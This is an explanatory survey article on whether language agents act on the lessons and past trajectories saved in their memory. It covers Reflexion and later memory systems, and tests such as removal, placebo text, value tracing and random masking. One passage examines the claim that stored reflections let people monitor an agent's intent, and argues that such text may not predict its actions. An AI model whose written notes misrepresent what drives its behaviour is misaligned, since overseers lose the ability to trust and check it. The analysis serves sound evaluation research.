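# Whether language agents act on the lessons stored in their memory

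## What is a stored lesson, and what would it mean to act on it?

A language agent is a large language model (a program trained to continue text) that runs in a loop. It reads a description of its situation, chooses an action and sees the result, repeating these steps until the task ends or it reaches its step limit. The action may be a click on a web page, a shell command, or a typed instruction to open a drawer in a simulated house. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its observations, actions and outcome. Many agents save their trajectories, or have a model summarize them as a few sentences of advice, and read the saved text before later tasks. A lesson is a short piece of saved advice drawn from one or more trajectories.

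Developers add these memories because the model does not learn as it works. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to an input, stay the same from one task to the next. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant without a memory, which on Monday retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Anything carried over from one attempt to the next has to be stored in text or files outside the model. People can read those files, which is a large part of their appeal. But reading them helps predict what the agent will do only if the agent acts on what they contain.

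Between the store and the model stands retrieval, the step that chooses stored items and places them in the model's input for the current task. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write the arrangement as a formula. At step $t$ the agent draws its action from

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M, o_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $I$ for its standing instructions, $o_t$ for what it currently observes, $M$ for the whole store and $m_t$ for the part that retrieval has brought in. A lesson in $M$ can have an effect only if it reaches $m_t$, and even then it competes with the instructions, the observation and what the model learned in training.

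### The Reflexion loop

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, March 2023) introduced the design that most later work builds on or uses as a comparison. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. *Reflexion* leaves the weights unchanged and uses written advice to change the program's behavior instead, which Shinn, Berman and colleagues call "verbal reinforcement".

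The loop starts when a language model, the Actor, attempts the task and produces a trajectory. An Evaluator then scores the trajectory in a way that depends on the task. For question answering, it compares the answer with the correct one. For programming, it runs up to six unit tests that the model itself wrote. For household tasks, it uses either a second model's judgment or a simple rule. The rule flags a problem when the agent has repeated an action and received the same response more than three times in a row, or has taken more than 30 actions.

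If the attempt failed, a model reads the trajectory, the score and the earlier reflections, then writes a new reflection, a lesson about the failed attempt for the agent to read before the next one. Ideally the reflection identifies the action that made the later ones go wrong and names a better one. The system adds this text to a memory that holds only the latest three entries for household tasks and questions, and only the latest one for programming. Then the environment resets and the Actor tries the same task again with the stored reflections in its input. The cycle repeats until the Evaluator passes an attempt or the trials run out. Formally, Shinn and colleagues define the agent's policy as the model together with its memory, and since the model is fixed, only the memory changes between trials.

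The loop is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version for controlling household devices in which the Evaluator scores each action and the memory again holds at most three reflections.

Experiments on such agents draw on a small stock of test environments, and five of them recur constantly:

- ALFWorld is a simulated household that an agent can work in by typed commands. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, provide 134 test tasks of six types, set in rooms that do not occur in the training tasks.
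- WebShop is a mock online store. The agent has to find and buy a product that fits a written request, and Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, stocked it with 1.18 million real products.
- WebArena consists of working websites that researchers host themselves: a shop, a forum, a code repository and a content management system. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, wrote 812 tasks for it and score each by whether the agent reached the goal, whatever route it took.
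- HotpotQA is a set of 113,000 questions about Wikipedia. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, designed them so that an answer takes more than one document.
- HumanEval has 164 Python programming tasks, each with test cases, by the count in *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024).

Reflexion's results come from 2023 models, but they explain why the idea spread. In ALFWorld, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 trials. Its completion rate was 22 percentage points higher than that of a baseline that also started afresh after each failure but wrote no reflections, and that stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. On 100 HotpotQA questions, using GPT-4 and a search tool, accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. On HumanEval, the agent solved 91% of the problems with its first submitted program, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone,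 the best published result until then.

The same paper also reports failures. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, while plain GPT-4 scored 80.1%. With a weaker open model, starchat-beta, HumanEval accuracy was 26% with or without Reflexion. In WebShop, the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections didn't help. The headline numbers don't show how much of the gain elsewhere came from the wording of the reflections, though the paper's ablations provide some evidence.

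### The claim that reflections can be read

Shinn and colleagues also presented reflections as something a person could inspect. They list "a more explicit and interpretable form of episodic memory over prior experiences" (episodic memory is the record of particular past events) among their method's advantages over traditional reinforcement learning. Under "Broader impact", they write that reinforcement learning "has suffered from its black-box policy and optimization setups", which have made interpretability and alignment hard. They add that verbal reinforcement "might address some of the issues" by making agents easier to interpret and diagnose. If an agent's use of a tool is too hard for humans to follow, for instance, "self-reflections could be monitored to ensure proper intent before using the tool".

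The paper makes this suggestion tentatively, with a "might" and a "could", and does not test it. Its experiments measure how often the agent succeeds, not whether someone who had read a reflection could predict what the agent would do next, as a monitor of the kind the paper describes would need to. Later designers describe their stored lessons in similar terms but without the hedging, often in passing, as though this followed from the lessons being in English.

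### From retrying a task to meeting a new one

A Reflexion agent writes notes for its own next try at the same task, so very narrow advice can be valuable. If the lamp was on the first desk, it will be there again after the reset, and a note of its location is more useful than any general rule about lamps, though it is no use in a different house. Luo and colleagues argue that most agent memory, including Reflexion, remains restricted to specific tasks. A lesson for new tasks has to hold when the room, website or question changes, and the agent has to recognise that it applies.

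The two uses also differ as evidence. An agent that improves when it retries a task may have benefited from the second attempt itself, not just from the note it stored. If an agent does better on a task it has never attempted, a second attempt can't explain the improvement, but something in memory other than the note might.

Four systems that carry lessons to new tasks recur in the research. The earliest is *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), whose agent retries its training tasks as in Reflexion. A model then compares failures with successes and maintains a list of general insights by adding, editing and voting on them. At test time, the agent reads the whole list along with a few successful trajectories from similar tasks, and attempts each task once.

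In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), a model keeps a single sheet of strategies and code snippets while it works through a series of questions. It revises the sheet as it goes without access to the correct answers, so it must judge for itself what to keep.

In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of content. The system draws lessons from both successes and failures, as judged by a language model. For a new task, a similarity search picks which lessons to add to the agent's instructions. The researchers call the lessons "both human-interpretable and machine-usable".

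*G-Memory* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is designed for teams of agents, whose conversations produce far longer records than a single agent does. It stores these records in three layers: general insights, past tasks, and the messages the agents exchanged. For a new task, the system finds similar past ones, uses them to retrieve related insights and trimmed message logs, and gives each agent the portion that suits its role.

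In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) later ran the same kind of test on all four systems. They call trajectories "raw experience" and lessons "condensed experience". ExpeL and G-Memory give the model both, whereas ReasoningBank gives it only lessons, so a ReasoningBank agent has no past run to copy.

### Five conditions

To say that an agent "learned from its memory" can mean several things, and a single household task is enough to distinguish them. Shinn and colleagues print two trials of a task in which the agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp, in a bedroom with two desks, six drawers and six shelves. On the first trial, the agent searches the drawers, then goes to desk 1 and picks up a mug. It overlooks the lamp on the same desk, tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and then moves to desk 2, which has no lamp.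 The agent writes that it has found one and twice tries to switch it on. Each time the simulator returns "Nothing happens", its stock response to a command that fails.

In the reflection that follows, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1, so it will go there next time. On the second trial the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

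This counts as acting on a correct lesson only if five conditions hold: the lesson is in the store, retrieval puts it in the model's input, its presence there changes what the agent does, the change is the one the text recommends, and the text is correct. Each condition can fail while the ones before it hold, as some invented variations on the lamp task show.

If the Evaluator is a language model and accepts the agent's false claim that it has found the lamp, the failed trial counts as a success and the loop stops without producing a reflection. A stored lesson can also be lost. If the memory holds only three reflections, the note about desk 1 drops out after the agent fails three more times.

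Retrieval can hardly go wrong in Reflexion, because everything in its small memory goes into the input. But if the note about the lamp were stored among several hundred others from many houses, a similarity search might match on the word "mug" and return advice about heating mugs in microwaves and washing them in sinks. The agent would then never see the note about the lamp, even though it was in the store.

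Now put the note in the input. The agent may start with drawer 1 anyway, exactly as it did before. Or it may go to desk 1 because desks are where lamps tend to be, and would have gone there had the note been blank. This second case is the treacherous one, because from outside it looks like learning: the advice was present, the agent did what it said, and the task succeeded. What is missing is reliance, meaning that the agent's decision changes when someone removes or alters the stored item and holds all else fixed. In the notation above, with $m_t'$ for the retrieved text minus the lesson, reliance requires that

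$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t) \neq \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t')$$

That is a comparison between two situations, and an ordinary run of the agent contains only one of them.

An agent can rely on a lesson without obeying it. Suppose the stored note is "go to desk 1". With the note in its input, the agent skips the drawers and searches the shelves. Without the note, it goes back to the drawers. The note has changed the agent's behaviour, but a person who had read it would have predicted the wrong move.

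Finally, suppose the reflection repeats the first trial's mistake and states that the lamp is on desk 2 and needs several presses. The agent reads this, walks to desk 2, and keeps pressing until its steps run out, getting "Nothing happens" each time. It fails because it followed an incorrect memory exactly.

The real reflection is a mixed case. It gives the lamp's location correctly, but its diagnosis, that the agent searched in the wrong order, is doubtful, although Shinn and colleagues present it as the insight that made the second trial succeed. According to Shridhar and colleagues, this type of task asks the agent to turn on a light while holding the object. On the first trial the agent stood at desk 1 holding the mug, with the lamp in front of it, and walked away, so the search order was hardly the problem. The advice about order also doesn't show up in the second trial, where the agent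 writes the same plan as in the first, to find the mug and then the lamp. The agent seems to have used the lamp's location and ignored the advice about order, but two trials cannot establish this, since it might have started at desk 1 without any note.

Success rates do not distinguish the conditions either. Suzgun and colleagues tested their cheatsheet on the Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24 from four given numbers. GPT-4o found a short Python program that searches all combinations, saved it, and reused it from then on, and its accuracy rose from 10% to 99%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same framework, went from 12% to 14% and kept doing the arithmetic without code. Claude's scores would look the same whether it never saved a usable program or saved one and ignored it.

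Which conditions matter depends on what someone wants from the lesson. Someone who wants the task done needs the lesson to be correct, or needs the agent to disregard it if it is wrong. Someone who reads the memory to predict what the agent will do needs the text to change the agent's decisions in the direction it recommends. The lesson doesn't have to be correct for this purpose, because an agent that faithfully follows a bad note is still predictable from the note.

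## How can one tell whether a lesson changed what the agent did?

Testing whether an agent relied on a lesson requires a matching run without that lesson. The simplest method is to switch off the whole memory, give the agent the same tasks and compare success rates. A developer can use this comparison to decide whether the memory is worth installing. It is weak evidence about the effect of the lessons' content, because switching a memory on changes several things at once.

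In ExpeL, any improvement may come entirely from the stored trajectories rather than the lessons. Adding lessons also makes the prompt longer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of this problem with skills, which are named, reusable written procedures for an agent, because deleting one both removes guidance and shortens the prompt. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, notes that a module that consumes tokens changes both what the agent knows and how much computing it does. An agent without the memory might catch up if it could use the same amount of computation for extra steps.

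In the run without memory, the agent also must not be able to get the lesson's information elsewhere, such as from a file left over from an earlier attempt. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) therefore starts each run without memory in a new workspace and a new session, and shares no history or cache folders between runs.

Looking only at the tasks where the agent chose to consult its memory can make the estimate of the memory's effect less accurate. Zhang gives an example in which every run has a 50% chance of success, with or without the memory, and the agent happens to consult the memory only in the runs that succeed. Those runs succeed 100% of the time, compared with 50% for independent runs without the memory, so the memory appears to add 50 percentage points even though it has no effect.

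### Altering the text

A more informative test keeps the memory section in the prompt but changes its contents. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their versions of this test with an ExpeL agent that has to find out why a Russian grand duke's wife died. Its memory contains a past run on a different question (which of two men died first) and two lessons. One lesson advises looking up the exact name or title when search results are ambiguous.

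| Test | What the agent reads instead | What a change in behaviour points to |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nothing, not even the heading | The memory section as a whole |
| Empty | The heading with a blank below it | Whatever stood below the heading |
| Shuffle (trajectories only) | The same steps in random order, with "Answer is CORRECT" before the first search | The order of the steps |
| Corrupt (lessons only) | The lesson with some words missing or replaced by error tags | The lesson's wording and internal logic |
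| Irrelevant | A run on another question, or remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" | The text's relevance to the task |
| Filler (lessons only) | Numbered lines of dots, asterisks, dollar signs and hash marks | The presence of any meaning at all |

The results are most informative when compared. If the agent does worse when the lesson and its heading are both removed, but not when the heading is left with nothing under it, the heading alone was enough. If the agent does as well with filler as with the real lesson, the lesson's meaning did not contribute to its success. Irrelevant remarks and filler are both placebo text, which replaces the lesson with something similar in form to test whether the content matters.

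If altering a lesson doesn't change what the agent does, how much that proves depends on how thorough the alteration was. In the printed example of a corrupted lesson, tags replace the words "or" and "title", but the advice to look up the exact name is still readable, so an agent that behaves as before may have understood it. The printed filler replaces two full sentences with a few symbols, so it changes the lesson's length as well as its meaning. The irrelevant run is faulty as well as off-topic. Its question is about a birthplace, but the agent searches for two mathematicians and answers "yes".

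In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) designed swaps that change either a skill's title or its procedure while keeping the other the same, to separate the effect of the name from that of the content. They also paraphrase the skill, which should make no difference to an agent that responds to its meaning.

If a test alters a lesson's text without also trying a paraphrase, a change in the agent's behaviour can be interpreted in opposite ways. Zhao and colleagues treat a change in behaviour after the text is damaged as evidence of faithful use. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tests each memory in its original form and an altered one, and treats the memory as unreliable if its benefit depends on exact wording. Which interpretation is right depends on whether the alteration changed the meaning.

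### Reliance and signed utility for one task

Hu and colleagues compute two numbers for each task. Let $d_v$ be the agent's decision with the item in its prompt, $d_\varnothing$ its decision in the matched run without the item, and $d^*$ the correct decision. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

$$r = \mathbf{1}[d_v \neq d_\varnothing], \qquad u = \mathbf{1}[d_v = d^*] - \mathbf{1}[d_\varnothing = d^*]$$

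Reliance, $r$, is 1 if the agent's decisions with and without the item differ, and 0 if they are the same. Signed utility, $u$, is correctness with the item minus correctness without it. It is +1 if the item turned a wrong decision into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. An agent that moves from one wrong answer to another has a reliance of 1 and a utility of 0.

Reliance and utility don't show why a decision changed. In one of Hu and colleagues' logic problems, Qwen2.5-14B answered "False" without a skill and "True", the correct answer, when given a procedure that didn't apply to the problem. That still counts as reliance of 1 and utility of +1. A reliance of 0 doesn't rule out an effect either, since the item may have changed how the agent reached the same answer.

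For an agent that takes many steps, the decision being compared can be the final result or a single action. Comparing single actions requires the two runs to be in the same situation. For search agents, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) keeps the earlier steps as recorded, deletes one document from a list of results, and lets the agent continue from there.

### When the flips cancel out

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with a lesson and the same 100 without it, and succeeds on 60 each time. The success rate suggests that the lesson did nothing. The task-by-task results could still look like this:

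| | Succeeds without the lesson | Fails without the lesson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with the lesson | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Fails with the lesson | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Average signed utility is (15 − 15)/100, or zero, but the outcome changed on (15 + 15)/100, or 30%, of the tasks. Measured reliance is at least 30%, because the agent may also have failed in two different ways on some of the 25 tasks it never solved. *Beyond Success Rate* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference and sum to separate a robot memory's net benefit from the robot's sensitivity to it.

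Fixed and broken answers can offset each other in the overall score. When Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a procedure under the wrong title, 42 of 300 answers changed from wrong to right and 46 from right to wrong, but accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. In *The Regression Tax* (2026), skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures, so the losses offset 59% of the gains.

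*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) points out that a memory can hurt only on tasks the agent gets right without it. Likewise, it can help only on tasks the agent gets wrong without it. In the invented example, the agent got 60 tasks right and 40 wrong without the lesson. The lesson spoiled 25% of the 60 and rescued 37.5% of the 40. On a benchmark where the agent nearly always fails, even a harmful lesson will look harmless because there are so few tasks it can spoil.

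### Allowing for chance

The example assumed that the lesson caused all 30 flips. But language models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw, and *MARO* (2026) notes that their outputs vary even under settings that should make them deterministic. If every task had a 60% chance of success with or without the lesson, chance alone would be expected to flip 24 of the 100 tasks (0.6 × 0.4) in each direction between two independent runs, more than the 15 in the table. If the agent instead always succeeded on the same 60 tasks without the lesson and always failed on the other 40, the lesson would have caused every flip. The table doesn't show where real tasks lie between these extremes.

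Running the agent a second time without the lesson can provide a control. Suppose the two runs without the lesson disagree on 20 tasks, 10 in each direction. Rerunning alone then accounts for roughly 20 of the 30 flips, leaving an excess of 10. If the two counts are treated as independent, the standard error of the excess is about 6 percentage points, so 100 tasks are too few to tell whether the excess is real. The excess also doesn't show which tasks the lesson affected. More runs per task help, but slowly. Zhang calculates that if an agent succeeds half the time both with and without the module, and runs three times per task in each condition, about 34% of tasks will still show fewer successes with the module.

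McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other. With 15 flips each way, it detects no difference. That result is correct for net benefit, but it doesn't show whether the agent relied on the lessons.

Rerunning a model can change a substantial number of outcomes by itself. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. When a component that runs after the ranking and cannot affect it was removed, the outcome still changed for 57 of 624 patients because the ranking model had run again. Overall scores can hide such changes. In *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026), answering the same questions twice from identical memory gave scores of 36.3 and 36.9, and *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026)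 reports stable totals for web agents despite large variation on individual tasks.

Small differences grow over long tasks. *The Replay Gap* (2026) restarts recorded runs partway through, either with a different model or with nothing changed. In one set of early restarts, the unchanged branches scored 0.63 on a measure of how far their later actions diverged, where 0 means identical actions. The branches with a different model scored 0.93. *Bridge Evidence* attributes everything that differs after a deletion to the deleted document, but unless the replay is exactly repeatable, some of the difference would have appeared anyway. Averaging over whole runs requires many of them. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36.

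Hu and colleagues ran each condition once, mostly with settings that minimise randomness, and did not estimate how much the answers would vary between runs. Their reliance rates therefore include an unknown number of answers that changed by chance.

Making runs perfectly repeatable doesn't remove the problem. In Luo and colleagues' robot experiments, exact repeats of one pair of memory tasks changed none of 388 outcomes. The smallest possible numerical change to the stored memory changed 11.9% of them, though that figure includes any effect of the procedure for installing the change. Replacing a stored fact with a different one had no clear effect beyond that of replacing it with another record of the same fact. The outcomes were sensitive to changes in the robots' memory, but the experiment could not show that the stored facts mattered. The equivalent control for a written lesson is to replace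 it with a paraphrase.

### Tracing, gradients and random masking

Value tracing doesn't need a second run, because the task is designed so that the agent can get a particular value only from memory. In the benchmark from *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026), a simulated customer agrees to a refund amount in one session, and the agent has to issue the refund in a later one. An automatic check confirms that the amount appears nowhere in the later session's inputs and that the agent can't work it out from its tools. If the agent then calls the refund tool with the exact amount, that amount almost certainly came from memory. Agents without memory never succeeded on these tasks, which suggests that the check works.

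Automatic tracing undercounts how often an agent uses values from its memory. A human judge agreed with the tracer on 93 of 100 cases. In the other seven, the tracer missed a value that the agent had used, typically because the agent had reformatted it. More fundamentally, tracing works only when a lesson contains a distinctive value, such as an address or an amount, so it cannot show whether an agent followed general advice such as "check the details before answering."

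Gradient-based attribution looks inside the model. Zhao and colleagues divide the prompt into instructions, lessons, past trajectories and the current trajectory, and estimate how strongly each part influences the output. For attention head $h$ in layer $l$ of the network, their score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{h,l} = A_{h,l}^{T} \odot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|$$

The matrix $A$ records how much the model draws on each earlier token (a word or piece of a word) when it processes a later one. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model assigns its output a low probability, and its derivative with respect to an entry of $A$ measures how much the loss would change if that entry changed slightly. Multiplying each entry by its derivative gives a high score to tokens that the model draws on and that matter to the output. This calculation takes too much memory for long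 prompts, so the researchers used an approximation that needs less, based on gradients at the tokens' input representations, and averaged it over each part of the prompt.

The calculation needs access to the model's weights, so it cannot be used on most commercial models. It also covers only the prompt just before the agent's final action. If a lesson led the agent to the right page at the first step, that visit is by then part of the current trajectory, and the calculation may attribute the lesson's influence to the trajectory instead. Averaging can hide the effect of a few decisive words in a long lesson, and the score has no sign, so it does not show whether the lesson helped or hurt. In one of Zhao and colleagues' own checks, the lesson slot's score rose in the early and middle layers after they emptied the slot, which is another reason for caution.

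Random masking deals with a different problem, that of telling many stored items apart. If two notes both place the lamp on desk 1, deleting either one changes nothing, and each looks useless. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, instead include each skill in the prompt at random, with a probability of 0.4, and repeat this for 12 random selections on 15 tasks, or 180 runs per model. The estimated effect of skill $j$ on task $i$ is

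$$C[j,i] = \text{success rate with skill } j - \text{success rate without skill } j$$

where each rate is taken over the selections that include or exclude the skill. Since the other skills vary at random, their influence averages out.

With 12 selections, a skill is present in about five and absent from seven. The standard deviation of one estimate can then be as high as

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{7}\right)} \approx 0.29$$

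or 29 percentage points, so a single value of $C[j,i]$ is very rough. Wang and colleagues average over the eight most similar tasks when they decide which skills to hide, and put the remaining noise at about 0.10. But they also measure how much a skill's effect varies by subtracting its lowest score from its highest across the 15 tasks. At the maximum noise level, and with roughly normal errors, a skill with no effect on any task would show a gap of about 1 on average. The estimates also describe a skill in the company of about 40% of the others, whereas a deployed agent may read the full library.

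### Sensitivity and obedience

To test whether an agent obeys a text rather than merely being sensitive to it, researchers have to know in advance what an obedient agent would do. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, ran such a test on a robot that takes a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same tray. Both trays are empty by then, so the robot needs its memory to know which one to choose. At that point, the researchers gave the robot's control program a memory of one history or the other and kept everything else identical. Changing the memory changed the movement in all 64 pairs, but both memories led to the correct tray on every repeat in only 20 pairs.

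The same design works for text. A researcher could give the household agent a note that the lamp is on desk 1, then restart it from the same point with a note that says desk 2, and see whether it goes to the desk named in each note. Hu and colleagues came close to this design when they tested a misleading skill. Their logic problems contain one-way rules of the form "if A, then B", and the altered skill allows the agent to reason backwards from B to A. In each problem, reversing one particular rule leads to a wrong answer, so an agent that follows the altered skill should make a specific mistake. GPT-5-mini answered 99% of the problems correctly with the proper skill and 81% with the altered one, which suggests that it sometimes followed the altered skill.

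The results are harder to interpret for a weaker model. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer on 29% of problems when given the correct skill and on 44% when given an irrelevant one. Without any skill, it got 48% of true-or-false questions right, about the same as guessing, so small changes to the prompt may have been enough to change its answers.

Zhao and colleagues sorted by cause the cases in which an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. For Qwen3-32B on shopping tasks, they attributed 79.2% to distraction, where the lesson drew the agent away from its goal, and only 8.3% to overreliance on the lesson's mistaken assumptions. The two causes are hard to separate, even in their own example of distraction. A user asks what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent answers without opening the order's details and, by its own account, is following a lesson that advises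 against opening them if the total is visible. The model acting as judge marks the answer as a failure.

The judge accepted the answer from the run without lessons, a refund of 365.42 dollars on order 170. But another example in the same appendix dates that order to May 2023, so it can't have been cancelled in 2022. If both answers were wrong, the lesson's signed utility on this task was 0, not the −1 calculated from the judge's verdicts, though its reliance is 1 in either case.

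## How closely do agents copy the past runs they retrieve?

Whole records of past attempts change an agent's behaviour more reliably than lessons do. When Zhao and colleagues altered both, their agents consistently depended on the records but often disregarded the lessons. The fullest measurements of how closely agents follow a past run come from *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, a preprint that Xiong, Lin and colleagues posted in May 2025. A revised version appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

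Both versions report what the researchers call experience following. When the current task closely resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output often closely resembles the output in that record. This helps if the stored output was right. If it was wrong, the agent may make the same mistake again, which is error propagation, and if the agent then saves the new run, the mistake is in the store twice. (Error reproduction is the corresponding loop for written lessons.)

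The preprint covers three agents. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about hospital records by writing code, and the researchers gave it 2,392 questions about MIMIC-III, a database of critical-care patients. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next three seconds, for 2,000 situations from the nuScenes driving dataset. CIC-IoT Agent reads measurements of network traffic from internet-connected devices and names the type of attack, if any, in 1,200 cases. The agents' records are shorter than full trajectories, and each pairs a past task with its output, which is code, a planned path, or reasoning and a verdict.

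| Agent | Records at the start | Records retrieved per task | How the researchers compare tasks | How they compare outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 100 | 4 | Text embeddings of the questions | A plagiarism detector for code |
| AgentDriver | 180 | 1 | The car's state, goal and recent path | Distance between the planned paths |
| CIC-IoT Agent | 100 | 3 | Average relative difference across traffic features | Text embeddings of the answers |

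A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For traffic, the relative difference between two values is the gap divided by the larger one, so packet rates of 80 and 100 differ by 0.2. For driving, the output similarity of two paths $v_1$ and $v_2$ is

$$\exp(-\lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2)$$

which is 1 for identical paths, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and about 0.02 at a distance of 2. The preprint is inconsistent about which paths these are. Its main text compares the agent's output with the retrieved record, but its appendix describes the comparison as one between the agent's path and the correct path. If the appendix is right, the driving score measures accuracy and reveals nothing directly about copying.

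### Four ways to fill the store

All agents started with the same records and differed only in what they saved afterwards. Under the fixed policy, the agent saves nothing and uses only the initial records. Under the second policy, it saves every run. Under the third, an automatic filter decides which runs to save. For driving and intrusion detection, this filter is a language model that judges the output. For health records, it is the agent's own signal that the task is finished. Under the fourth, a strict filter saves a run only if it agrees with the known correct answer, which simulates a human checking every result. In driving, a path passes the strict filter if its average distance from the recorded one is below 2.5 metres.

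The revised paper changed some of the numbers. Ida (2026), *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, is a set of Japanese slides from August 2026 about the paper. The results it lists for the fixed, save-everything and strict policies in health records and driving are within half a point of the preprint's. The results for intrusion detection are very different, so the table gives both. All figures are percentages of tasks done correctly.

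| Policy | Health records | Driving | Intrusion (preprint) | Intrusion (Ida's slides) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 | 71.50 |
| Save everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 | 59.90 |
| Automatic filter | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 | 74.00 |
| Strict filter | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 | 85.40 |

For health records and driving, an agent that saved everything did worse than one that saved nothing, even though it ended with more than ten times as many records. The preprint's intrusion results hardly distinguish the policies, because the largest gap is just over 3 percentage points and the standard error of a difference between two policies, with 1,200 cases, is about 2. In the later figures, the gaps are wide and the policies rank in the same order as for health records.

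The slides also describe three automatic filters of increasing quality: GPT-4o-mini, the somewhat stronger GPT-4.1-mini, and GPT-4.1-mini after further training on 300 runs labelled right or wrong. As the filter improved, the success rate in driving rose from 36.92% to 40.01% and then 47.37%. For health records, it rose from 26.19% to 32.21% and then 34.66%. For intrusion detection, it fell from 74.00% to 68.80% with the second filter, then rose to 79.50% with the third.

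The number of records doesn't explain these differences. In the preprint's driving experiment, the automatic and strict filters left almost the same number of records, 1,161 and 1,178, but success rates differed by 14 points.

A store can also be useful when most of its records are wrong. With the automatic filter, the health-records agent ended with 1,881 records, about 1,780 of them from its own runs. It answered about 750 questions correctly in the whole experiment (31.35% of 2,392), so at least 1,000 of the saved runs, more than half the store, had wrong answers. Its accuracy was still nearly twice that of the agent with 100 correct records. This result would be hard to explain if agents simply repeated whatever they retrieved. Perhaps a program that returns the wrong answer can still show the agent which table to open and how to join it to another, so copying parts of it would help.

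### Similar answers without copying

Xiong and colleagues find that output similarity rises with input similarity for all three agents. They interpret this as agents following their records more strictly when the tasks are more alike. But similar tasks usually have similar right answers. Two cars approaching a red light at the same speed should both brake, so their planned paths will look alike even if neither was copied from the other.

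The revised paper's fourth agent, RegAgent, makes it possible to write this objection down exactly. According to Ida, RegAgent has to predict a number $y = w^\top x$ from a list of numbers $x$, where the weights $w$ are hidden from it. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the correct answers satisfy

$$|w^\top x - w^\top x'| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

so inputs that are close together must have answers that are close together. A program that knew $w$ and had no memory at all would show the same correlation as an agent that copied. RegAgent doesn't know $w$, and whatever it learns about the function has to come from the six records it retrieves. That shows it uses them. It could still be working out the function from the six examples, which is different from repeating the nearest answer.

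The preprint's charts also make the correlation look stronger than it is. They show running averages over the whole sequence of tasks, so neighbouring points on the curve share nearly all their data. Both averages also drift in the same direction, because the closest match to each new task gets closer as a store grows.

A better measure would subtract the similarity that would exist anyway. Let $e_r$ be the output in the retrieved record, $e$ the agent's output with that record in its input, $e_\varnothing$ its output on the same task without the record, and $s$ the similarity score. Copying would show up as a positive value of

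$$\mathbb{E}[s(e, e_r)] - \mathbb{E}[s(e_\varnothing, e_r)]$$

The preprint reports only the first term, so it is unknown how much of the similarity comes from the record and how much from the tasks.

### Replacing the stored outputs

Two further experiments with AgentDriver are more informative because they change the records themselves. In one, Xiong and colleagues built a second version of each storage policy. For every task, this version retrieved the same past situations as the original, but with the correct path in place of the one the agent had planned. Because the tasks are the same in both versions and only the stored answers differ, similar tasks can't account for a difference between the two.

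From the start, the agent did worse with its own saved paths than with the correct ones. With the save-everything policy and the automatic filter, the gap widened as the run went on. With the strict filter it narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths. When the stored paths were correct, the save-everything and automatic policies performed about equally well. This suggests that those two stores differed mainly in the quality of their paths, and that it mattered little which past situations they contained.

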